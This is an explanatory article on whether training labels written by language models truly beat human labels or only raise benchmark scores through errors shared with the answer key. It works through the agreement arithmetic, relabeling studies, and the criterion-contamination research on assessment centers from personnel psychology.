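# When training data relabeled by AI beats human labels: better labels or a benchmark that shares the labeler's bias?

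## What does it mean to say that machine labels beat human labels?

In supervised learning, a machine learning model learns from examples that come with answers, called labels. A spam filter learns from emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and a search engine from pairs of questions and passages marked "relevant" or "not relevant". For decades, researchers, trained assistants, or crowd workers hired online by the task supplied these labels. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to label new data or to relabel old data, which means replacing some or all of the existing labels in a training set.

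Developers who relabel training data with AI often find that a model trained on the new labels scores higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an answer key. The machine may label better than people did. But the score could also rise without better labels if the answer key contains the same mistakes or habits as the machine's labels. Likewise, a key that people wrote may favor labels that people assigned.

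The claim that machines are better labelers than humans goes back to *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), which compared gpt-3.5-turbo with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who received the same written instructions. Across four sets of tweets and news articles, the model's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Accuracy meant agreement with trained political science students, counted only on texts where two students had agreed on the label.

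In *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, Liu objected the same year that this depends on who does the human labeling. Liu cited a test in which GPT-4 classified reviews as positive or negative with 93% accuracy, while well-trained workers reached 95.3%. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that LLMs also compared well with crowdsourcing pipelines that monitored workers and pooled their answers, and that attention has since shifted to expert-level labeling.

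### The standard experiment

To compare human and machine labels, a developer takes one set of inputs and gets two labels for each input, one from a human labeler (H) and one from a machine labeler (M). The developer trains the same model twice with the same settings, once on H's labels and once on M's, and compares the two trained models' benchmark scores. Since only the labels differ, any gap larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the labels.

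Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) ran a clean comparison of machine and human labels in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence, for instance whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. The usual training data is SemCor, a corpus with 226,036 human sense labels. They had GPT-5.5 and the open model Gemma 4 31B separately relabel all of it, and each model disagreed with the human labels on a little over 21% of the words. They then retrained three older systems, BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, and scored them on Raganato ALL, a benchmark whose human labels predate both LLMs.

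| System | Score with human labels (%) | With GPT-5.5 labels | With Gemma 4 31B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.66 | 81.06 | 79.83 |
| ESCHER | 79.57 | 82.39 | 81.61 |
| ConSeC | 81.62 | 84.06 | 84.10 |

The result is less uniform on tasks where people disagree about the labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. They used 3,800 comments labeled by either crowd workers or an LLM, and tested the models against majority votes of the crowd. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Replacing the human labels with GPT-5.2's changed macro-F1 by between −0.004 and +0.034, depending on the model. With labels from Qwen3.5, an open LLM, all four models scored lower than with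 human labels.

### What the score measures

Behind every set of labels stands the thing they are meant to record, such as whether a passage really answers a question. This is the target, T. Nobody has a list of T's values, or there would be no need for labelers. What the developer has is the benchmark's answers, B. For a trained model *f* and a randomly chosen test item, two quantities are therefore in play:

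- score = probability that *f*'s answer equals B
- accuracy = probability that *f*'s answer equals T

They are the same if B is always right. Where B is wrong, a model loses a point for giving the right answer and gains one for making the same mistake as B.

The choice of answer key can reverse a ranking. Philippov and colleagues scored one fixed set of predictions against three versions of the key. On the original, SANDWiCH, a specialized system, led GPT-5.5 by 86.6% to 85.4%. On a version that Maru and colleagues corrected by hand in 2022, it trailed by 86.1% to 91.8%. On a version that three lexicographers corrected further, it trailed by 85.2% to 95.6%. GPT-5.5 helped select the items for that last review, so the final result calls for some caution, but SANDWiCH also trailed on the 2022 key, which was made before GPT-5.5 existed.

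### Four explanations for a gain

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the real search query "do goldfish grow" as an example. Suppose a training set has a passage about keeping goldfish, which H marked "not relevant" and M marked "relevant". The benchmark contains a very similar passage, and B has it as "relevant". The model trained on M's labels gets the point and the model trained on H's labels misses it. At least four things could explain this result, depending on what the passage says and how the labels were made.

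**M makes fewer errors.** Suppose the passage answers the question by explaining that these fish keep getting larger all their lives, without using the word "grow". If a hurried worker overlooked this, M did not, and whoever made the benchmark independently got it right, then the gain is real.

Training data for search has many such gaps. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to recheck passages that counted as irrelevant in MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions. In more than half of the training examples, GPT-4o judged at least one of these passages relevant. In many of these cases, no person had labeled the passage irrelevant. The original assessors looked at a few passages per question and picked out the good ones, and developers treat the rest as irrelevant by default. *ARHN* (2026), which relabels similar data with open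 models, also attributes the problem to incomplete annotation. Improving on these default labels is useful, but it is weak evidence that the machine judges passages better than an attentive reader would.

**M shares errors with B.** Now suppose the passage is about algae growing in a goldfish bowl and never mentions the size of the fish. H was right to reject it. M accepted it because the words matched, and B contains the same mistake, perhaps because another LLM wrote the key. The model trained on M's labels therefore earns a point for a wrong answer. Personnel psychologists call this kind of outside influence on a measure "criterion contamination". The effect requires M and B to share errors more often than chance would produce, and LLMs do tend to err in the same direction. Yu and colleagues had four open models from four developers judge whether passages were relevant. By the standard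 of human assessors, all four erred mostly by being too generous, which happened in 19% to 45% of cases, while they were too strict in only 2% to 11%. These models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

People share errors too. If the hurried workers who label the training data and those who write the key skip the same kind of passage, H gains undeserved points. This makes the sense-labeling result harder to dismiss, because the machine labels won on a human key that should, if anything, share its errors with the human training labels. GPT-5.5's answers also fit the 2022 correction much better than the original key. One would not expect that from a model repeating the original key from memory, although GPT-5.5 might have learned the public benchmark's answers, mistakes included, during its own training.

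**M shares a convention with B.** Suppose the passage says that an adult goldfish needs a bigger tank than a young one, which implies that goldfish grow but doesn't say so. If the instructions never covered implied answers, the target leaves open whether the passage is relevant, and neither label is an error. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, has four grades: non-relevant, related, highly relevant and perfectly relevant. When researchers reduce these to yes or no, they conventionally count "related" as no. A different benchmark could count it as yes and be no less correct, and a lenient labeler would score better on that benchmark.

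LLMs often grade more leniently than humans. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), 1,009 of 4,412 machine grades differed from the human grade by at least two steps, and the machine grade was higher in 92.2% of those cases. Many of these cases seem to be borderline passages that are on topic but lack details the query asked for. Whether the higher grade is a mistake depends on what the labels are for.

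Philippov and colleagues checked for one convention. WordNet, the dictionary they used, generally lists a word's most common sense first, and annotators may default to it. If relabeling had only brought SemCor closer to a benchmark with the same bias, the gain should have appeared on words whose correct answer is the first sense. Instead, the systems trained on GPT-5.5's labels gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on words with some other answer and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on first-sense words. The first-sense convention therefore doesn't explain the gain. Labelers and answer keys can still share other conventions, and this kind of test can only detect those that researchers think to check.

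**M is more consistent, so its labels are easier to learn from.** Suppose the training set has hundreds of passages like the one about tank sizes, labeled by a dozen workers, some of whom count implied answers while others do not. A model trained on H's labels gets contradictory answers to nearly the same question. M applies one rule throughout, which a model can learn from fewer examples. The model trained on M's labels may therefore score higher even if those labels are right no more often than H's.

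AI labels can be much more consistent than human ones. In the experiment by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the randomness setting, while two trained annotators agreed on 79% of texts and two crowd workers on 56%. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) studied the task of naming the distorted pattern of thinking in a message to a therapist, on which human annotators had agreed only about a third of the time. A small model, MentalRoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 0.559 at picking the main distortion when trained on GPT-4's labels and 0.384 when trained on human ones. However, each version was tested on labels from its own source, so the scores mostly compare how learnable the two sets of labels are. Three psychology experts then reviewed 101 messages on which the two sources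 disagreed, without knowing which label came from which source, and their choices split about evenly.

Consistency also has a drawback. When a model trains on enough labels from many workers, their scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but a mistake that M makes every time does not, and the model learns it as reliably as everything else.

A gain can have more than one cause. A few thousand changed labels will usually include corrections, errors that the benchmark shares, and borderline cases, and the benchmark score combines their effects.

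### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Write *f*<sub>H</sub> for the model trained on human labels and *f*<sub>M</sub> for the one trained on machine labels. "Machine labels beat human labels" can then mean any of the following:

- The labels are more accurate: P(M = T) > P(H = T).
- The trained model is more accurate: P(*f*<sub>M</sub> = T) > P(*f*<sub>H</sub> = T).
- The trained model scores higher: P(*f*<sub>M</sub> = B) > P(*f*<sub>H</sub> = B).

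The standard experiment shows only the inequality about scores. Inferring the trained model's accuracy from those scores requires some reason to think that B's errors and conventions do not favor M; the algebra of shared errors shows how far a score can mislead without one. Inferring the labels' accuracy from the model's accuracy requires another argument, because a model can improve for other reasons, such as more consistent labels or more of them. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, 24,774 training labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. On ModernGBERT, one of their four models, macro-F1 was 0.726 with the human labels, 0.760 with the same number of machine labels, and 0.771 with the larger machine-labeled set. On german-bert, another of the four, the human labels still beat the larger set, 0.740 to 0.718.

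Their study also shows that we can learn little about the labels themselves from a good score. Crowd workers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labeled hostile. GPT-5.2 may flag too many comments, the crowd may miss hostile ones, or the two may have different thresholds for hostility. Hakimi and colleagues point out that an answer key made from crowd votes penalizes any classifier with a different threshold, so their benchmark may well understate how good the machine labels are.

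Philippov and colleagues describe the 21% of changed labels as disagreement, not an error rate. They argue that the changes are mostly corrections based on how the retrained systems performed. This argument infers label quality from scores, so it depends on both of the steps above. Their check on first senses supports the step from score to model accuracy, but it is weaker evidence on whether the labels are more accurate or only more consistent.

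### Relabeling as routine

A developer may reasonably care only about the trained model. In *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026), Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues at Apple trained a model on human relevance judgments, used it to generate millions more for App Store search, and added these to the human labels. The new ranking system did very slightly better on separate human judgments. In a worldwide live test, the share of search sessions that ended in at least one download rose by 0.24%. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which, on unfamiliar kinds of data, search models trained on LLM labels outperformed those trained on human labels.

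By late 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, offered relabeling as part of a service for training small models on the outputs of larger ones. The user opens a dataset, clicks "Relabel" and picks a model, which writes a new answer for every entry. The original answers typically come from a model already in production, so one model's labels usually replace another's. In its documentation, CoreWeave recommends relabeling when a stronger model can correct weak or inconsistent answers, but warns that it can also pass on the stronger model's mistakes or style. The user can then train a new model on the relabeled answers and use the same answers as the primary reference in an evaluation.

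CoreWeave's *Evaluations Quick Start* describes the next step, in which a third model, the judge, compares each answer from the new model with a reference answer. A score of 50% means that the two are on a par. According to CoreWeave's *Evaluations*, the test uses separate validation rows, so the new model cannot pass by memorizing its training examples. But the reference answers can come from the same model that relabeled the training data. That is sensible for a customer who wants a cheap copy of an expensive model, since closeness to the expensive model is the whole aim. However, a score of 50% would then be no evidence that relabeling improved the data, because the new model was trained on the relabeling model's answers and also tested against them. The user can choose the original answers as the reference instead, but the score still depends on the judge, which is itself a language model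 and may have the same habits as the one that did the relabeling.

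## When can a less accurate labeler score higher on a benchmark?

A less accurate labeler can outscore a more accurate one if enough of its mistakes are also in the answer key. For yes-or-no labels, we can work out how many shared mistakes are enough by counting.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each label says whether a passage is relevant. A labeler and a benchmark then agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, because with only two possible labels, two wrong ones must be the same. Write *a* for the labeler's accuracy and *b* for the benchmark's. If their errors are independent, so that knowing where one is wrong tells us nothing about the other, both are right on a share *ab* of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If they are wrong together more often than this, the excess is the covariance of their errors, *c*:

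- *c* = P(both wrong) − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

This excess counts twice. Suppose one of the labeler's mistakes moves from an item that B has right to an item that B has wrong. Labeler and benchmark disagreed on both items before, and now they agree on both. Therefore:

- agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*c*

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the same formula in terms of error rates and uses it to estimate the accuracy of three or more classifiers from how often they agree with one another.

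Suppose that on a benchmark of 1,000 items, H is right on 920, M on 880 and B on 900. If all errors are independent, H shares 8 of its 80 mistakes with B, and M shares 12 of its 120. H then agrees with B on 836 items (83.6%) and M on 804 (80.4%). Both score below their true accuracy, but H, the more accurate labeler, still scores higher.

Each further mistake that M shares with B adds two items to M's score. M draws level with H at 28 shared mistakes, where *c* is 0.016, and overtakes it beyond that. In other words, M wins once it is wrong on more than 28% of the benchmark's errors, where chance alone would produce 12%. In general, M overtakes a better H whose errors are independent of B's when:

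- 2*c* > (*a*<sub>H</sub> − *a*<sub>M</sub>)(2*b* − 1)

The right-hand side is H's true lead, reduced because the benchmark is imperfect. The worse the benchmark, the less overlap M needs:

| Accuracy of the benchmark | Share of its errors that M must exceed to overtake H |
|---|---|
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 98% | impossible |

In the last row B has only 20 errors, and M would trail H even if it shared all of them.

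If H also shares errors with B, *c* in the condition becomes M's covariance with B minus H's covariance with B. The condition also applies with H and M swapped, so an answer key written by people can put a less accurate human labeler ahead of a more accurate machine, and the required overlap is the same.

In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a more extreme case. A classifier that was right on 80% of cases was scored against a reference that was right on 90%. With independent errors, the classifier appeared to be 74% accurate. When it shared all of the reference's errors, it appeared to be 90% accurate, which matches the formula with *c* = 0.08. Other measures changed even more. When 100 of 1,000 cases were truly positive, only 31% of the classifier's positive labels were correct, but 65% appeared correct with shared errors. Foody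 also tested a classifier no better than a coin toss against a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases. With shared errors, its apparent Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, reached 0.65.

If a classifier makes every error the reference makes, a less accurate reference gives it a higher score. Foody's 80% accurate classifier would score 82% against a reference that is 98% accurate, and 98% against one that is 82% accurate. These scores are upper limits because real classifiers rarely share all of a reference's errors, and how many errors AI models do share has to be measured.

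### How errors come to overlap

M and B can share many errors without either copying the other, simply because both are lenient. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 passages are truly irrelevant. B wrongly accepts 100 of them, M wrongly accepts 120, and neither makes any other mistake. Even if M's mistakes fall at random among the irrelevant passages, it will accept about 30 of the 100 that B wrongly accepts, which is more than the 28 shared mistakes it needs. The four models that Yu and colleagues tested all erred mainly by accepting irrelevant passages, so a benchmark labeled by a lenient LLM could favor them even if that LLM was unrelated to them. A labeling convention shared by M and B raises M's score in the same way.

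Overlap can also help the stronger side. In *Designing image segmentation studies*, Gibson, Hu and colleagues (2017) derived a similar condition for algorithms that outline organs in medical images, and tested it on 30 MRI scans of the prostate. The scans had two sets of reference outlines, a careful one by an experienced clinical reader, which a second reader checked, and a cheaper one by a graduate student without clinical training. For one pair of algorithms, the gap in accuracy was 4.0 percentage points by the careful reference and 3.4 by the student's. Nearly all of that 0.6-point difference arose because the student's errors tended to favor the weaker algorithm. But in 17 of the 45 pairs they compared, the student's errors favored the more accurate algorithm and exaggerated its lead.

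A score alone is weak evidence of how much a classifier's errors overlap with the benchmark's. If a benchmark is 90% accurate, a classifier that scores 90% on it may have any true accuracy from 80% to 100%. If its errors were independent of the benchmark's, it would have to be perfect to score 90%, so a score clearly above the benchmark's accuracy is a sign of shared errors. Developers can seldom use this sign because they seldom know their benchmark's accuracy. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for classifiers whose errors are not independent of the test labels.

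Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give an example of two spam filters, one wrong on 0.5% of messages and the other on 1.0%. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, the better filter's measured error rate can be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and the worse one's anywhere from 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter could score higher. However, when they ranked 17 real filters on about 80,000 emails, switching between three sets of test labels produced no statistically significant reversals in the ranking. This is some reassurance about noisy benchmarks in general, but less about relabeling, because all 17 filters had learned from the same users' labels and there was no special reason for any of them to share errors with one set of test labels.

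### More than two classes

With three or more classes, two wrong labels can differ, and then the labeler gets no point. Write *s* for the share of jointly wrong items on which labeler and benchmark give the same wrong answer:

- agreement = *ab* + *c* + *s*[(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *c*]

With two classes, *s* is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With five classes and wrong answers picked at random, *s* is 1/4, and M must be wrong on more than 40% of the benchmark's errors to outscore H, up from 28% with two classes. But if M always picks the same wrong class as B while H's wrong answers remain random, the threshold falls to 25%. More classes therefore protect a benchmark only if the labeler and the benchmark tend to be wrong in different ways.

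### What training adds

The formula applies to anything that assigns labels, including a trained model, so the relevant accuracies in the standard experiment are those of *f*<sub>H</sub> and *f*<sub>M</sub>. The more accurate model may be the one trained on the less accurate labels.

In an idealized case, the human labels are 80% accurate and their errors are random, so every passage is equally likely to get a wrong label. Since the training set has many passages of each kind, a model that predicts the majority label for each kind will usually be right. The majority is right 94% of the time among five similar examples, and more than 99.9% of the time among 25. With enough data, *f*<sub>H</sub> makes no mistakes.

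The machine labels are 90% accurate. M always accepts passages that repeat the words of the query without answering it, and these make up a tenth of all passages. Since the training data contains no correctly labeled examples of this kind, *f*<sub>M</sub> learns M's mistake as if it were part of the task, and its accuracy stays at 90%.

| | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 90% |
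| Accuracy of the trained model | 100% | 90% |
| Score if B is wrong on the same tenth as M | 90% | 100% |
| Score if B is wrong on a random tenth | 90% | 82% |

If B makes the same mistake as M, the model trained on machine labels, *f*<sub>M</sub>, scores ten points higher on the benchmark than the model trained on human labels. Experts who check a sample of each set of labels will also find the machine labels more accurate. Yet the model trained on human labels is more accurate. *f*<sub>M</sub> still scores higher if B is wrong on just over half of the passages where M makes this mistake and right on everything else, which would make B almost 95% accurate.

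In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated two kinds of labeling error: random mistakes and overuse of one label. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels in five classes, corrupted the labels, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. With random errors, the network was more accurate than its score on the corrupted labels suggested. When the simulated labeler overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and if the overuse was strong enough, its score was higher than its true accuracy. When inputs and labels were only weakly related, this could happen even if two labelers' agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.8 on the kappa scale, a level many researchers in the field took as a guarantee of good data. Reidsma and Carletta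 had human labelers in mind, so the scores of models trained on human labels could also be inflated in this way.

### How far real labels depart from the idealized case

The idealized case assumes that training removes all random errors, but removing more than half of the human errors is enough to make *f*<sub>H</sub> more accurate than *f*<sub>M</sub>.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model based on ModernBERT-large, a language model with about 395 million parameters, to answer questions such as which department should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones but left the labels of the 1,065 test items unchanged.

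| Wrong labels added to the training set | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9 |
| 10%, random | 86.7 |
| 20%, random | 83.5 |
| 40%, random | 78.1 |
| 20%, always the same wrong option for a given right one | 79.4 |

Random errors in a fifth of the labels lowered the score by 3.4 points, so their effects mostly averaged out. Patterned errors at the same rate lowered it by 7.4 points. Even this pattern was milder than the one in the idealized case, because about 80% of the labels for each option were still correct and outnumbered the wrong ones. Each result with added errors comes from a single training run. An LLM wrote both the training and the test labels, so the experiment shows how models respond to errors but not what errors people make.

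How much label error averages out also depends on the model and its settings. Khan and Misri trained a simpler classifier on the same corrupted labels, and it lost 6.9 points when a fifth of them were randomly wrong. Cormack and Kołcz found a similar result with real human mistakes. They trained spam filters on volunteers' labels, which differed from the test organizers' more careful labels on 6.9% of messages. The best filter was closer to the organizers' labels than its training data was, differing on only 1.8% of messages. The same algorithm differed on 6.0% when it was set to fit its training labels more tightly.

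Machine labeling errors are better described as patterned than random. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), the accuracy of labels from Llama-3-70b varied more from class to class than that of labels with a similar rate of random errors. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that small classifiers trained on LLM labels were less accurate than those trained on reference labels, varied more between training runs, and stopped improving earlier. Filtering out uncertain labels and combining several models only partly helped.

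If a model learns the labeler's mistakes, it should be about as accurate as the labeler. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik found this in a task where models find and classify names in a text (*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, 2026). Their LLM labels came from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, measured against each dataset's reference labels.

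| Dataset | Small model trained on reference labels | Small model trained on LLM labels | The LLM itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The models trained on LLM labels stayed within about three points of the LLM, as one would expect if little of the LLM's error had averaged out. The reference-trained model may well be better than the small model trained on LLM labels, but the gap of 9 to 17 points between them probably overstates by how much, because the reference labels used for training and testing come from the same dataset and follow the same conventions. Depending on the dataset and the prompt, 8% to 34% of the LLMs' errors were names with the right type but different boundaries, which a difference in conventions can easily produce.

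The weakest assumption is that human errors are random. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that random errors do little harm to neural networks, and that errors do more harm when their likelihood depends on the item's features, which it described as the most human-like kind. An earlier study of spam filters had also found that users' real mistakes do more harm than random ones, but Cormack and Kołcz concluded that the two do about equally little harm, and that errors in the test labels had distorted the earlier result for the best filter. However, they defined the correct label as whatever most users would choose, so a misunderstanding shared by most users would count as correct rather than as a systematic error.

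When human errors have a pattern, the result of the idealized case can be reversed. Suppose hurried workers always reject passages that answer a question without using its words, which make up a tenth of all passages. The machine makes twice as many mistakes, but at random. If similar workers wrote the benchmark, the human labels score higher on both the benchmark and an expert audit, even though the model trained on the machine labels is more accurate.

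## What did personnel psychology learn about contaminated criteria?

Personnel psychologists faced the problem of shared bias long before machine learning researchers did, because they usually judge hiring tests against other people's opinions. They check whether a test picks good workers by comparing employees' test scores with a criterion, which is a measure of job performance and often a supervisor's rating. The test's validity is the correlation between the two, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. If the supervisors' ratings are wrong in the same way as the test scores, a poor test looks valid.

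### The criterion problem

No employer can measure everything it wants from a worker. Thorndike (1949) called this complete goal the "ultimate criterion", and *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (National Research Council, 1991) points out that any real measure only approximates it. The ultimate criterion plays the same role in hiring as the target T does in labeling.

Psychologists were slow to examine their criteria. *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) reports that employers in the early twentieth century wanted to reduce accidents and staff turnover, which were obvious criteria, so researchers concentrated on finding tests that predicted them. By mid-century they had produced hundreds of validity studies, but had taken much more care over the tests than over the measures of performance. In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion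 Bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists treated validation almost as their trademark but gave little systematic thought to constructing criteria.

Brogden and Taylor distinguished four kinds of criterion bias, which SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, still uses:

- **Deficiency:** the criterion leaves out something that matters. A soldier's training grades may not cover the handling of equipment.
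- **Contamination:** the criterion includes something that does not belong. The same grades may depend more on verbal ability than the job does.
- **Scale unit bias:** equal steps on the scale stand for unequal steps in performance. Going from 1 to 2 may take much more improvement than going from 4 to 5.
- **Distortion:** the criterion combines its elements with the wrong weights.

The weights used to combine performance measures can greatly affect how valid a test looks. The US Marine Corps scored riflemen on a set of practical tasks and combined the results using weights chosen by experts. Scores on a written aptitude test correlated 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire. The National Research Council notes that the aptitude test would look more valid if navigation got more weight, and less valid if shooting did.

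A criterion also needs relevance, which Gottfredson defines as the relation between the kind of performance it measures and the organization's goals. A measure of how fast clerks serve customers may be perfectly accurate and still have little relevance for a shop that mainly wants customers to come back.

Not every bias affects which test looks best. Gottfredson takes from Brogden and Taylor the point that a bias does this only if it correlates with the tests. Suppose a criterion is the sum of true performance and some irrelevant influence, such as skill at written exams. If we scale test scores to have a standard deviation (SD) of 1, then:

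- validity = [cov(test, performance) + cov(test, influence)] / SD(criterion)

Suppose a criterion is the sum of job performance and an irrelevant influence, which are independent and vary equally. One test correlates 0.5 with performance and another 0.4. If neither test correlates with the influence, their validities (correlations with the criterion) are 0.35 and 0.28, which are too low but in the right order. If the weaker test also correlates 0.2 with the influence, its validity rises to 0.42, above the better test's 0.35. Errors that a labeler shares with a benchmark can reverse the ranking of two labelers in the same way.

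### How a test and its criterion come to share a bias

A supervisor's rating is most simply contaminated when the supervisor knows the employee's test score. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee did very well on a critical reasoning test. The score may then influence the rating as much as the employee's decisions do. A similar problem in medicine is called incorporation bias, where doctors use a test's result to make the diagnosis that is supposed to check the test. Employers can avoid this problem by not showing supervisors the scores.

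A manager who interviews an applicant and later rates the new employee's work may also carry the same first impression into both judgments. To prevent this, employers need someone else to rate the work.

But a different rater may have the same idea of a good employee. Two managers who have never discussed a candidate may both favor people who speak confidently, and each will seem to confirm the other's judgment. Neither secrecy nor a change of rater removes this shared bias, which is the closest precedent for relabeling. The LLM that labels the training data and the one that writes the benchmark may come from different companies and still tend to make the same mistakes.

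### Do assessment centers predict good managers or promotions?

Psychologists have studied this kind of shared opinion mostly in assessment centers, programs where candidates, usually for management jobs, spend a day or more on simulated tasks such as working through a manager's inbox or joining a group discussion. Trained observers, called assessors, rate the candidates on qualities such as leadership and then agree on an overall rating. AT&T ran the first assessment center in industry in 1956, and by the late 1980s more than 2,000 organizations used them.

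In 1977 Klimoski and Strickland suggested an explanation for the success of these ratings. Assessors are often managers and know what kind of person gets ahead in their company. If they rate candidates accordingly, and the managers who later decide on promotions favor the same kind of person, the ratings will predict promotions whether or not the promoted candidates manage well. This became known as subtle criterion contamination.

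*Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) combined 107 validity figures from about 50 studies. After correction for unreliable criteria and the limited range of candidates, the average validity was 0.53 when the criterion was a rating of management potential and 0.36 when it was a rating of job performance. This fits Klimoski and Strickland's explanation, since a rating of potential is close to a guess about who will be promoted.

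However, if assessors mainly know who gets ahead, they should also predict actual careers better than performance. The average for promotions, salary and similar measures of advancement was again 0.36. The corrections make this comparison less clear, because Gaugler and colleagues treated career records as perfectly reliable and performance ratings as much less so. Before correction, the averages were 0.30 for careers and 0.25 for performance, so any advantage in predicting careers was small.

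They also tested for contamination directly by coding, for each validity figure, how far knowledge of the assessment results could have affected the criterion. They saw no plausible threat in 50 of 105 cases, but in 5 cases contamination could have explained most of the result. Validity was no higher where the threat was greater (the correlation was −0.07, not statistically significant). It was also no higher in studies of centers whose results the employer used in practice. Supervisors' knowledge of the results therefore does not explain why assessment centers seem to work.

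This leaves subtle contamination untested, as Gaugler and colleagues acknowledged. A comparison between studies can only detect an influence that is stronger in some than in others. Managers can share an idea of what makes a good manager without seeing any results, so this idea may have raised validity about equally in studies with and without the obvious kind of contamination. Likewise, the errors of a benchmark's author and the machine may be correlated even if the author never saw the machine's training labels.

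Several studies looked for more specific signs of a shared picture. *Understanding the Assessment Center Process* (Lievens and Klimoski, 2001) describes an experiment by Staufenbiel and Kleinmann in which students acted as assessors. The researchers told them whether the company's leadership culture was competitive or cooperative, then showed them four fictitious candidates. The students mostly gave higher ratings to candidates who fit the culture. This suggests that assessors can pick up a company's preferences quickly, but the experiment did not measure how much of the validity of real assessment centers comes from this.

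Lievens and Klimoski also report that assessors' ratings had a validity of 0.09 when the assessors had known the candidates for two years or less, and 0.50 when they had known them longer. Long acquaintance may help assessors judge candidates correctly, but it also gives them time to learn what colleagues and supervisors think of the candidates. A rating that repeats a candidate's reputation will agree with the supervisor's rating even if the reputation is undeserved.

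McEvoy and Beatty (1987), in *Unanswered Questions in Assessment Center Research*, followed about 50 police managers whom an assessment center had rated on several qualities. Those ratings were unrelated to ratings of the same qualities on the job four years later. McEvoy and Beatty saw this as support for subtle contamination, because it suggests that assessment centers do not work by measuring the qualities they are supposed to measure. But with 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

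A rival explanation is that assessors cannot rate separate qualities well. Lievens and Klimoski note that in studies measuring several traits by several methods, ratings of the same quality usually agree poorly between exercises, while ratings of different qualities within one exercise agree closely. *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (2024) argues that this failure is now beyond reasonable doubt, though almost all of the ten experts who responded to a similar argument in 2008 disputed it. If ratings of separate qualities are poor measures, they would fail to predict later ratings with or without a shared picture of who gets ahead.

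Other findings count against subtle contamination. In Gaugler and colleagues' data, validity was higher when the assessors were psychologists than when they were managers, although managers should know more about who gets promoted. Russell and Kuhnert (1992), in *New Frontiers in Management Selection Systems*, describe a center that flew in professional assessors who knew neither the participants' employers nor their jobs. The employers never saw the results, yet the overall ratings correlated 0.26 with supervisors' later ratings. These assessors could not have applied a particular company's preferences, but Russell and Kuhnert point out that they may have shared the supervisors' general stereotype of a manager.

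The most telling result comes from Russell and Domm (1995), *2 Field-Tests of an Explanation of Assessment-Center Validity*, which compared assessors' ratings of retail store managers with appraisals by the managers' superiors and with store profit. The ratings correlated 0.22 to 0.28 with the appraisals and 0.32 to 0.35 with profit. If the ratings reflected only a shared opinion about good managers, they should have predicted the appraisals better than the profit. Profit is also a flawed criterion, since it depends on the store's location, and a company may give its best stores to the managers it already favors. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that subtle contamination accounts for all of the validity of assessment centers, though how much it accounts for remains unknown.

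### Testing the work itself

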